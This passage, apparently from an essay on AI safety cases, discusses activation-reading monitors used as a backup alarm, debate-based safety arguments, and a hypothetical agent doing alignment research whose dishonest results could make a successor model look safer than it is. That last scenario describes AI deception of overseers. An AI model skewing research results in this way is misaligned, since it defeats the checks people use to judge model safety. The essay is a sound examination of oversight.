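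Companies can also use a doubtful method where its failure would do little harm, as Anthropic does when it uses activation-reading tools as a secondary defence. An extra alarm that misses half of all problems is still useful, provided that nobody removes another safeguard because of it. The danger comes later, when the alarm has been silent for a year and someone proposes cutting the other checks to save money. There may have been no problems, or the alarm may have missed them, as Palmer's stain missed the bacteria.

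A safety case can be a poor reason to release a model but a good reason to continue research. The institute's sketch gives debate researchers a list of definite problems and critics specific claims to attack. If researchers found that tangled arguments usually defeat honest debaters, they would know which part of the case had failed and could look for a different form of debate.

If a company uses the imagined agent to study alignment, it may also rely on some of the agent's results as evidence in the safety case for the next model. A dishonest agent could then make that model look safer than it is. Before using the results in the safety case, the company needs to check them in a way that does not depend on the agent's honesty.
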